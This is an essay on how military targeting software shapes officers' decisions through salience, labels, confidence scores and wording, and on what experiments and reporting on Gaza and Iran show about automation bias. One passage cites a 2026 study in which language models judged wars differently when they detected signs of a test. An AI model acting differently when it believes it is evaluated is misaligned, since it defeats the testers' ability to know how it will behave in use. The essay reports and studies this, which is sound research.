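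The underlying idea is that attention can be faulty, just as beliefs can. Noggle proposed in a 1996 paper, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a belief falls short of its ideal when it is false, and that attention falls short when someone focuses too much on what matters less for the choice.

Suppose an entry shows a lorry in a bright red box, with a note in small grey type that a clinic is 60 metres away. Both facts are true and both matter, but the display makes the lorry look much more important than the clinic. By Noggle's standard this is manipulative, and outlining the clinic in red as well would correct it.

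How much the display should emphasise the clinic depends on how much the danger to its patients should count against the value of destroying the lorry. The rule of proportionality requires the officer to judge that, but a designer who decides how large to print the estimate of civilian harm has already taken a rough position on it. The designer also has to choose colours and type sizes in advance for thousands of entries, so emphasis that suits most of them will be wrong for some.

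Philosophers who see manipulation as trickery disagree about whose standard of relevance applies. Noggle (1996) used the influencer's own standard, so a designer who sincerely thought that weapons should be highlighted in red and clinics in grey would not be manipulating anyone. Others, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the resulting state of mind is in fact faulty, so a sincere designer could still be manipulating people.

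Sometimes there may be no designer's judgement to examine. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different interfaces and keeps whichever produces more of some behaviour. Targeting software could settle on its colours this way, keeping those that led to the quickest approvals. Philosophers disagree about whether to call such an influence manipulation without intent, something merely like manipulation, or manipulation that derives from the designer's lack of care, but on any of these views the officer's attention would be misdirected.

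### Dimmed aircraft

Emphasis can also help people notice the right things. St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005), in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, had 27 experienced US Navy users monitor a crowded airspace in a simulated air-defence task and respond to serious threats. An algorithm continuously assessed how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. The dimming improved the timeliness of responses to threatening aircraft by 25 per cent compared with an ordinary display, and helped most with threats in more peripheral locations. It had very little effect on which aircraft the users judged to be significant threats.

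The dimming therefore seems to have changed where people looked first more than what they concluded. Users distrusted the algorithm enough to spot-check its assessments, yet 25 of the 27 preferred the dimmed display. This is close to the best case for a salience nudge, since people noticed it, could set it aside and were glad to have it.

The result fits St. John's earlier experiment on lists of responses, in which colours made little difference but a shorter list changed the orders officers gave. A dimmed aircraft is still on the screen, so a user who doubts the algorithm can look at it. But an officer with 50 seconds for each candidate target may not check many dimmed items, and dimming would then be harder to tell apart from leaving them out.

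### Labels on a rifle or a camera

Object-detection software can label only the kinds of object in its library, so an object outside the library gets no label, however important it is.

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested whether such labels affect decisions to shoot. They asked 81 officer cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy to imagine protecting colleagues with a remotely controlled gun. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger carrying a gun, camera or phone approached or walked past a colleague. The cadets could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders allowed this only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect ones and some had none.

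The labels made no significant difference to whether the cadets decided correctly, and what the stranger was carrying mattered far more. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logit model, a standard tool for yes-or-no choices, they imply that in the sharper footage of one scene the cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle, but only about 29 per cent of the time when the stranger had a camera. That would mean they usually shot the person with the camera, and correct labels did not detectably reduce these shootings.

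These results don't rule out an effect of labels. For the same scene, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, but within the margin of error they could shift an evenly balanced decision by about ten percentage points in either direction. Labels might also matter more when the picture is poor. In the blurrier footage, cadets without labels did somewhat worse in one scene and somewhat better in the other, and neither difference was significant.

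Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets may have ignored the labels because the instructions warned that they could be wrong. The cadets may also have trusted their own eyes more than an unfamiliar technology. Either explanation would count against the assumption, shared by enthusiasts and critics of military AI, that soldiers will always give weight to the software's output.

The cadets, however, had something to look at. An officer reviewing a lorry in a drone image is in a fairly similar position and can compare the label with the picture. But when software has flagged a man because of his phone calls and movements, the officer may have no picture that could show whether the label is right. The experiment therefore gives little reassurance about the kind of list that +972 Magazine reported from Gaza.

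### Anchors

Numbers can influence people even when they know the numbers mean nothing. UXmatters' *The Anchoring Effect in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, by Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky. Participants spun a wheel and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 45 per cent among those whose wheel stopped at 65 and 25 per cent among those whose wheel stopped at 10. Tversky and Kahneman called this effect anchoring, in which people start from a number they have just seen and adjust too little.

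A confidence score, unlike the wheel, can carry information. Someone who becomes more confident about a target on seeing 0.92 may be reasoning well, in Levy's sense, provided the change is no larger than the score justifies. Experimenters also find it hard to tell how people use such a number. Collins, in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, criticizes a study of AI advice because the experimenters could observe only disagreement with the AI. People who agreed may have adjusted too little from an anchor, or may have deferred to the AI unless they saw a clear reason not to.

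An officer who adjusts too little from the score might do better by forming an estimate before seeing it, while one who defers to the software needs to know when it is likely to be wrong.

Officers can't rely on their own sense of certainty to check the score, because the score may have influenced it. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment in which people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence that the AI displayed. An officer's certainty about a high-scoring target may therefore not be independent evidence that the score is right.

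Hiding the score until the officer has made a first judgement doesn't remove the problem either. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people answer 20 logic puzzles alone, then see a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence and decide whether to change their own. Participants were more likely to accept wrong answers labelled high confidence and tended to reject right answers labelled low confidence.

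Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels were well calibrated, which in this study meant high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. It rose by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. A label that is high only for right answers practically reveals the answer, so a real system probably could not achieve the 20-point gain, since even an excellent classifier is sometimes confidently wrong.

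### What 0.92 does not mean

Suppose an entry in the invented list reads "military lorry, 0.92". There are at least three things wrong with the natural interpretation, that a strike would have a 92 per cent chance of being lawful.

A confidence score may not be a probability. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 92 per cent of the detections that receive 0.92 fit the label. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) describes uncalibrated scores, which may be too high or too low, as pervasive in deployed AI systems. It warns that users may not know this and may take the scores as accurate.

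A score that is calibrated in one place can also be wrong in another, for the same reason that top placement meant less in the invented town than at the front line. If the software is calibrated at the front, where 30 per cent of lorries are military, a score of 0.92 multiplies the odds that a lorry is military by about 27. In the town, where only 5 per cent are military, the same multiplication gives a probability of about 59 per cent, although the screen still shows 0.92. The calculation assumes that military lorries look the same in both places, and that civilian ones do too.

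Finally, the label describes what the object is, not whether anyone may attack it. A military lorry may be an ambulance, and a man with a rifle may be a civilian, as the instructions to the Australian cadets pointed out. Dobos and colleagues similarly write that "precision is not distinction". Proportionality depends on further facts, such as the size of the bomb and who is nearby at that hour, and on a judgement about how much those facts matter. Even if the software correctly gave a missile launcher beside a crowded clinic a score of 1.00, the officer would still not know whether the strike was proportionate.

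Designers could easily reduce this confusion by printing what the number refers to, for example "resemblance to a military lorry: 0.92". They could also test the score against local conditions before displaying it as a probability.

### The same harm in two wordings

Wording can change how people respond to a number even if they understand it. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. The risk to civilians from the same strike can also be described as "a 90 per cent chance that no civilian is hurt" or "a 10 per cent chance that a civilian is hurt".

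Wording has a less obvious effect on choices between a certain outcome and a gamble. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) summarizes the usual finding that people tend to prefer the certain outcome when the alternatives are gains and become more willing to take risks when they are losses.

Suppose ten civilians live near a launcher. Striking now would kill two of them. Waiting for a smaller bomb gives an 80 per cent chance that none of them dies and a 20 per cent chance that the launcher fires first and all ten die. The expected number of deaths is two either way. Officers who follow the usual pattern will lean towards striking now if the screen presents the strike as saving eight people for certain, and towards waiting if it presents the strike as killing two for certain. Wording that emphasizes harm can make a single strike look worse, but it can also make a gamble look better, so a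 designer can't assume that it always makes people more careful.

The estimate has to take some form, but the law gives designers some guidance. Proportionality concerns the harm that attackers expect to cause, so a display that gave only the number of likely survivors would draw attention away from what the rule is about. Always showing both figures, in the same order and size, would at least prevent anyone from choosing the wording to suit a particular strike.

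### Software that responds to wording

Framing can also influence language models, which may now help rank targets. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, gave seven models 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, with the chance of success set at four levels. They worded each chance as a gain or a loss, such as an 80 per cent chance of success or a 20 per cent chance of not succeeding. The wording changed the recommendation in 32.4 per cent of cases.

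The recommendation switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 per cent of cases, and 98 per cent of these changes involved "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. This would still matter on a target list, because the entry might disappear from the officer's screen. The wording changed the recommendation in about 22 to 63 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

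Loss wording can make a model more likely to choose a risky option over a safe one, as it does with people. Without extra information, the six models in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) chose the safe option between 27 and 79 percentage points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. Giving them up to four cards of information narrowed the gap for most. GPT-4.1's gap fell from 62 points to 4, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66, so more information doesn't reliably remove the effect.

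Another danger is that a model's choices stay the same while its probabilities, which an officer might see on a target list, change with the wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* tested a model called Jev, which nearly always chose the certain option however the question was worded, but its probabilities responded strongly to the wording. In an edited version of the task they moved in the opposite direction, with loss wording lowering the probability of the risky option by about 11 points on average. Someone who checked only Jev's choices would have thought it almost immune to framing.

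Framing can also affect models when there are no probabilities to reword. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, retold moral, medical, legal and personal dilemmas without changing the facts, and the models' decisions flipped 28.6 per cent of the time on average. Much of this was ordinary instability. In three small models, retelling the story to emphasise particular values flipped 36 to 47 per cent of decisions, but paraphrasing alone flipped 18 to 22 per cent. More vivid wording had about the same effect as a paraphrase.

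These studies used civilian cases, and newer models may be more consistent. If the weakness carries over to targeting, the officer would find the influence very hard to notice. One analyst might write that some men "entered a house after dark" and another that they "came home for the night". If a language model ranks the first report higher, the officer sees only a position on a list. Saghai's test for an easily resistible influence requires that the officer be able to become aware of it, and nothing on the screen would show that the wording had affected the ranking.

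Probabilities are the easiest part to fix. In a smaller test with three models, Zhang and colleagues restated each probability in a standard form before the model gave its advice, and the share of recommendations that changed with the wording fell from 34.2 to 6.7 per cent. A sentence about men and a house has no equivalent standard form. Hwang and colleagues found that existing remedies, such as changing the model's instructions, made models more sensitive to framing, while their own method, which alters the model's internal processing, made them less sensitive.

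An army could look for this weakness by feeding its software differently worded reports of the same events and comparing the rankings. But a model may behave differently in a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports that signs of a test changed how 20 models judged wars that differed in their chances of success and their civilian and military victims. The army's comparison would therefore be more informative if the reports looked like the ones the software handles every day.

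## Whether officers notice and resist the machine's advice

The reviewing officer can reject a recommendation, whatever rule or wording lies behind it. Saghai's test is how easily an ordinary officer could do so in a real review. Researchers have tested something close to this on thousands of civilians, on American cadets and on Israeli military personnel, and the people with military training mostly resisted. Reports from the wars in Gaza and Iran are less reassuring, though they may contradict the experiments less than they seem to.

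Officers may defer too readily to a machine's advice (automation bias), or they may reject it when it is right or trust it less than equally good human advice (algorithm aversion). Both errors can kill people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which failures of the Patriot system's automated tracking and identification helped cause three deaths, and partly blames an organizational habit of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Simply teaching officers to distrust software could therefore prevent some mistakes and cause others.

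### Friendly or enemy aircraft

In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and Japan. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or wholly hidden. After most answers, an adviser offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change the original answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained, and whether its identification was right.

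Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the 80,158 cases in which they received advice. This figure includes both people who corrected a mistake and people who gave up a right answer, so it does not measure automation bias. It also includes cases in which the advice matched the first answer, so participants must have changed their answer more often than this when the advice contradicted them. Many had good reason to, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, and guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has a reason to reconsider, in Levy's sense, when they learn that a well-tested system disagrees.

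The pattern of switching suggests that participants responded to some of the relevant reasons. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Participants with perfect practice scores also switched less often when the algorithm was still in testing (16 per cent) than when it was well tested (about 20 per cent). But participants who distrusted AI in general took little notice of how well tested the algorithm was.

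The predicted chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI to 25 per cent for those in the middle, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures measure only how often people switched, and they may have been right to. In a smaller but more informative analysis of people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one rose from around 50 to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased.

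### Cadets and civilians

Officers have training that most of these adults lacked. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main comparison covered only AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

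| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed their answer to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change their answer after right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent overstate both groups' resistance, because the denominators include trials in which the advice was right and automation bias was impossible. The fairer comparison is in the last row of the table, which comes from a statistical model of the wrong-advice trials alone, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Cadets still did much better, with a plausible range of 4.4 to 12.1 per cent against 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians.

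Kahn and colleagues call the 44 and 45 per cent figures algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. The data don't support this. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, we would expect about 524 trials with advice, including those where it matched the cadet's first answer. The reported total of 516 is close to that, so it seems to include the matching trials. About half of the 516 would have involved right advice, and if all 229 cases were refusals, cadets would have refused right advice nearly nine times out of ten. In most of those cases the cadet had probably already identified the aircraft correctly and had no reason to change. The experiment therefore provides fairly good evidence of how often cadets follow wrong advice, but little evidence of how often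 they reject right advice.

It is also unclear why the cadets were more resistant. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in decision-making and AI probably helped, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were all American volunteers, while the civilians came from nine countries and had taken part three years earlier, before ChatGPT's release. The cadets were also much better at recognizing the aircraft. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap in resistance, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill.

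The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the experimenters described the adviser as well tested and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. Civilians of the same age hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made no significant difference to the cadets. By the standard of reasons-responsiveness, the cadets did well, since testing is a good reason to trust an adviser and being a machine, by itself, is not.

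But the cadets' trust was justified only if the description of the adviser was accurate. Even when the adviser was described as extensively tested, its advice was as likely to be wrong as right. Officers in a war also depend on what others tell them about testing. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for talks in Geneva between governments and other groups, warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test it, and that in practice "the battlefield has become a testing ground." An officer with the cadets' good habits would be badly misled by a system whose developers overstated how thoroughly they had tested it.

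### Human analyst or software

Identifying aircraft is very different from approving a strike. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa, studies a task closer to that decision. The researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who considered proposed strikes based on intelligence from either the software or human intelligence officers.

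Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from humans, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. Shereshevsky reports that this gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and that there was no evidence of automation bias in the experiments. A reader of the paper, commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), says that the more detailed version gave three points of source data for each strike, and that participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes.

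This is the best evidence so far against the common assumption that officers defer to software because it is software. It is weaker evidence that they examine its proposals carefully. Suppose, to invent some figures, that participants approved 90 of every 100 strikes proposed by an analyst and 80 of every 100 proposed by the software. The researchers would be right to report algorithm aversion, but participants would still have approved most of the software's proposals. Preferring the human source is also not always a bias, since an analyst can answer questions and can get into trouble for a careless answer.

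Extra detail could have raised approvals of the software's proposals in two ways. It may have let participants check the intelligence, giving them a better reason to approve. Or it may only have made the screen look more thorough, which would have raised approvals of bad proposals too. An experiment could separate these by including wrong recommendations and measuring whether people given more detail reject more of them. Shereshevsky writes in the abstract that explanations "promote more thoughtful evaluations", which favours the first possibility. However, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review suggesting that explanations can encourage misplaced trust if they are too simple or too hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI.

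### Trust on a questionnaire

Senior American officers also say that they are wary of AI. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55 years old, and published the results as *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). The officers read about an AI technology that the US Army might use in a large war against an equally strong enemy, and rated their trust in it. Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, randomly varying nine features of the description to measure how much each one affected the officers' trust. These features included the technology's purpose, its precision, how much control humans kept, and how many civilians died.

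On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a human and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Civilian deaths mattered much more, with trust falling by 0.31 between the lowest level of deaths and the highest. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, "no matter how good it is."

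These officers responded to considerations that ought to matter, but they were rating a technology, and their ratings may not predict whether they would act on a particular recommendation. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve technologies they don't trust. An officer could likewise doubt the software and still approve a candidate target, because the commander expects a certain number of approvals or because a refusal would need explaining.

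### One recommendation at a time

None of these experiments used a target list like the invented one, which ranks 12 candidates and has the first already selected. Most of the differences suggest that officers at work would resist the machine's advice less than the participants did.

In the aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, and the screen reminded them of it before they made a final choice, so they had to abandon their own judgement to be misled by the advice. An officer reading a target list sees the software's recommendation first and may never form a separate judgement. Kahn and colleagues report that the most effective designs against automation bias get people to verify the output independently, which their own experiment partly did.

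The participants also assessed one thing at a time, so the order of a list could not sway them, and they could not run out of time before the twelfth entry or miss a target that the software had left out. Kahn and colleagues say they could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gives no alert. Talbert's triage trap is such an error, and a cadet who rejected all the wrong advice could still fall into it.

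Ten rounds are also too few for anyone to get used to a system. The Australian cadets who seemed to ignore AI labels were also using an unfamiliar tool. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was consistently very accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. The aircraft adviser was wrong half the time. An officer whose software has been right on 200 lorries in a row may look less carefully at the next one, and none of these experiments tested that situation.

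The experiments also lacked consequences and pressure, and no commander was waiting for an answer. Lushenko concedes that the survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and anxiety of a crisis, which are the kind of circumstances relevant to Saghai's conditions. An officer who is able to resist the machine may also have orders not to. Kahn and colleagues add that an army's procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy deserves, and that the resulting mistakes would not be automation bias in any individual.

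### Twenty seconds

CIGI's *AI at War*, from a Canadian think tank, summarizes the account of the Lavender system in +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. In the first weeks of the war in Gaza, Lavender reportedly marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Reviewers reportedly often took less than 20 seconds to approve a target, even though about 10 per cent of the identifications were reportedly wrong. If the error rate and the total are both right, around 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. According to Responsible Statecraft, soldiers then entered the results into another program, which used AI to warn them when a suspect had gone home. A reviewer who checked only whether the suspect was a man would have had no time to consider who else lived there.

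Each review could have taken longer than twenty seconds. Reviewing 37,000 people at that speed would take one person about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the work would take about 6,170 hours, or a month of eight-hour days for 26 people. The Israeli targeting directorate reportedly had hundreds of staff, which fits Amoroso and colleagues' view that the organization itself created the time pressure.

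The Israeli military rejects the account and describes Lavender as a database. Later reporting has also cast doubt on the 20-second figure. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, say it was "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

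The disagreement is partly about what the reviewers were for. An anonymous reviewer's account of 20 seconds could be true of one unit or one stage of the process while other people did further checks. Nobody outside the army has seen records that would show how long the whole process took for each strike. But the later explanation doesn't make the software's score less important. If commanders decided in advance that a certain score was good enough, the score largely determined the outcome before any reviewer saw the entry. A slow review would then have changed the outcome only if the reviewer had the authority to demand more than the score.

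Other evidence points to decisions by commanders. NZ Herald reports that, according to a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant in 2014. The Israeli organization Breaking the Silence says the army accepted about 15 for a low-level member of Hamas in the Gaza war. The military says its assessments comply with the law of armed conflict. Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) quotes an Israeli intelligence source who told +972 Magazine that the army knew how many civilians were in each home and that "everything is intentional."

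This would also explain why Israeli personnel showed algorithm aversion in an experiment while reports describe people in the same army approving the software's targets almost automatically. Participants in the experiment could say no without consequences. They may also have been more careful because researchers were watching, as another of Schneier's readers suggested. The reviewers in the reports worked within limits their commanders had set, in a war that began with an attack that killed 1,200 Israelis. The experiment also linked vengefulness to approval. If orders explain the rapid approvals, training reviewers to be more sceptical would not have helped much.

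### A thousand targets in a day

The 2026 strikes on Iran raise a similar question about pace. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but this doesn't prove that nobody could have reviewed them properly, because many people can work at once and staff may have examined some of the targets long before the war. In Georgia Tech's account, a scholar who used to be a US Navy intelligence officer attributes the army's ability to use AI at all to decades of investment and experience, and to skilled people.

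The key question is how much human attention each target received, and efficient software can reduce it. Kahn and colleagues repeat an estimate that a US Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If each group worked around the clock on a thousand targets a day, the larger one would have 48 hours of human work for each target and the smaller one 29 minutes. Nobody has said that 20 people chose the targets in Iran, and much of the work that Maven replaced was probably copying and forwarding. But some of the people doing that work may have noticed problems in what they copied, and automating it removes their chance to do so.

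Kahn and colleagues also describe information reaching senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take. Whether this improves deliberation depends on how commanders use the time saved. They could spend it on doubtful cases, as defenders of these systems hope, or on more targets.

### The school in Minab

During the Iran war, a strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

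The deaths and the use of Maven in the campaign are established, and Claude was reportedly used with it. It is not established that either system proposed the school as a target, ranked it or described it wrongly. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and had said that a human makes the final decision.

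Knowing that a human made a decision tells us little about how they made it. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that AI companies set a very low bar when they promise only to keep humans involved in fully autonomous weapons, because this draws attention away from software that selects, prioritizes and validates targets. An officer may have approved the Minab strike after weighing good but old evidence, or after ignoring good evidence on the screen, and a human would have made the final decision either way.

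The causes that officials reportedly gave would be different failures. If the intelligence was out of date and nothing available to the officer showed this, approving the target was what Levy would call reasoning from bad information, rather than automation bias, and an officer who read the entry carefully could have made the same mistake. If the officer followed the software despite a warning that the building was a school, that would be automation bias in the full sense. Given the legal presumption that protects schools, even an inconclusive warning should have stopped the strike until someone had checked. "Too much reliance on AI" could describe either case, or a decision by commanders to cut the number of people who checked targets.

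The remedies differ too. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* argues that the duty to verify targets applies at every stage, and that some precautions are possible, and sometimes necessary, outside the human operator's work. For example, software could refuse to propose any building whose latest image is more than a month old. That rule would help with stale intelligence but not with an officer who ignores a warning. To find out which remedy Minab needed, investigators would have to know when the last image was taken, what the entry displayed, who had raised a warning and whether it reached the person who approved the strike.

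## Whose good a nudge is for

The reviewing officer can decline what a target list suggests, but the people on the list live or die with the result. Public-policy nudges seldom divide things in this way. An employee who stays in a pension scheme by default also pays into it and later draws the pension, and the usual defence of nudging relies on this. That defence has five conditions, which come partly from Thaler and Sunstein, in *Nudge*, partly from critics such as Gingerich, and partly from the everyday examples that both sides use:

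- The nudge makes choosers better off "as judged by themselves".
- Opting out is easy and cheap.
- The nudger could defend the method in public.
- The nudger answers to the people who receive the nudge, usually as voters.
- People can undo a choice that turns out badly.

### Better off in whose judgement

Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, distinguishes three kinds of case that the phrase "as judged by themselves" covers. Edna, a professor, thinks she ought to join her university's retirement plan but never gets round to it, so automatic enrolment gives her what she already wanted. Joan drinks more than she would like, and cuts down after her university runs a campaign like the one in Montana. Mary has no settled view about health insurance, and would be equally happy with the cheap, basic plan or the expensive, fuller one if it were the default. Her approval can't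 show which default to set, so Sunstein thinks the choice architect must ask directly which plan would be better for her, or find out what well-informed people pick for themselves.

A reviewing officer is like Edna in some respects. The officer already wants to hit military objectives and spare civilians, and a good ranking helps with that, much as a satnav helps a driver who has decided where to go. Sunstein, who makes the satnav comparison, thinks nudges should leave people's ends alone and improve their means. The officer is closer to Mary when deciding whether to strike a particular lorry, having no view until the entry appears. Sunstein's remedy for such cases would transfer quite well. A designer could give experienced officers the same candidate targets with plenty of time and nothing pre-selected, and see which ones they approve.

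Asking the officer afterwards would be much less useful. Whether an officer regrets approving a strike on a lorry will depend on whether they learn that it carried a family. People may also approve of a result only because the nudge has changed what they want. Sunstein acknowledges this worry and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother. A year of using the same software's rankings may strongly shape an officer's idea of what a target looks like.

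None of this concerns the people with the most at stake, such as the man in the lorry, who neither receives the nudge nor designs it. The economist Robert Sugden stresses that Thaler and Sunstein's standard refers to the judgement of the person who receives the nudge, not that of the planner who designs it. Sunstein accepts a limit of this kind in *As Judged by Themselves* (2016), where he thinks the standard ordinarily works as a test of what officials do "at least when third parties are not at risk."

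Asking the people on the list instead would not repair the standard. The crew of a missile launcher would judge themselves worse off after any attack, even a lawful one, so a standard that needed their approval would rule out fighting altogether. A pacifist might welcome that, but it would not help anyone choose between two ways of arranging a screen. The standard therefore gives no reason for or against a nudge towards striking, and a designer who wants to defend one has to argue from military advantage and civilian harm.

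### Exit, publicity, votes and second chances

An easy exit keeps a chooser free, and it also lets her correct a default that doesn't suit her. Gingerich points out that nudges succeed or fail across whole populations. An employer can survey its staff and make the health plan that suits most of them the default, but it can't know what every employee would prefer, so the default is a rough guess. An employee it doesn't suit can opt out, and she is well placed to decide because she knows her own circumstances. A sorting rule is also a rough guess, about thousands of lorries. The farmer whose lorry happens to look military knows that he is an exception, but only the officer can opt out, and the officer may have no way of finding out what the farmer knows. So even if the officer can reject an entry with one click, that doesn't protect the farmer in the way that opting out protects an employee.

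The demand for a public defence holds up better. Thaler and Sunstein take it from the philosopher John Rawls, whose "publicity principle" bars a government from choosing a policy that it could not or would not defend openly to its citizens. They evidently thought it relevant to war, because they suggest that the people behind the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq, might have benefited from using it. An army could announce, without helping the enemy, that its software never pre-selects an approval, and it would find it hard to defend in public software that did. It has a better reason to keep its threshold for missile launchers secret, because an enemy who knew the threshold could exploit it.

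The principle concerns a government's own citizens, but the people at risk from a strike usually live in another country. Hansen and Jespersen argue that a nudge may be unacceptable even if it satisfies the principle. Schubert (2015), in *On the ethics of public nudging*, also finds it unsatisfactory and adopts Bovens's stricter requirement that people be able to spot a particular nudge, and so "blow the whistle" if the government goes too far. With a target list, hardly anyone except the officer and a few colleagues could do that.

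Voters have even less control over target lists. Gingerich worries that nudging weakens democratic control because people notice it less than they notice a mandate. If a hospital makes its stairs attractive and obvious, visitors may never realize that somebody wanted them to walk, but they would probably notice a ban on the lifts. *Nudge and Democracy* (Crooked Timber, 2011) adds that Thaler and Sunstein give ordinary people no means of correcting the experts who steer them, so the experts can't systematically find their own mistakes. Employees who dislike a default can at least complain. The farmer has no vote in the attacking country, and he can't complain if the strike kills him. The army can still learn from the entries that officers reject, but those reveal only the mistakes an officer noticed.

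An officer cannot undo a strike but can often reverse a decision not to strike. A candidate passed over in the morning can appear on the list again in the afternoon, unless it has fired or moved away by then.

### Nudges for other people's benefit

Opt-out organ donation never had a paternalist defence, because it helps recipients, not the donor. According to *Behavioral Architecture In Health Care* (AMA Journal of Ethics, 2020), donation rates rose by 16 to 30 per cent in countries that switched to opt-out. Despite the large benefit to patients waiting for organs, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine advised against the change in America, because it thought the country lacked the conditions for an ethical system of presumed consent.

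Schubert suggests judging nudges by whether people can plausibly be seen as having chosen them, rather than by who benefits. A person who rearranges the fridge to avoid temptation, for example, has chosen to be influenced by the arrangement. If a nudge can be seen this way, he writes, the gap between paternalistic and other nudges closes. A nudge towards organ donation might qualify, because any citizen could need a kidney one day and anyone can refuse to give one. A nudge towards striking is much harder to see as chosen, because the farmer has not agreed to anything, though the officer may have agreed to rely on the software.

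Organ donation also differs from targeting because the person nudged is the one who gives up the organ. A closer parallel would involve people who are nudged while deciding for somebody else.

### Doctors and their patients

Hospitals nudge their doctors for the sake of patients. The University of Pennsylvania's health system changed the default in its electronic records, and the share of prescriptions for generic drugs rose from 75 to 98 per cent. It also began referring heart patients for rehabilitation unless the doctor opted out, and the referral rate rose from 15 to 80 per cent.

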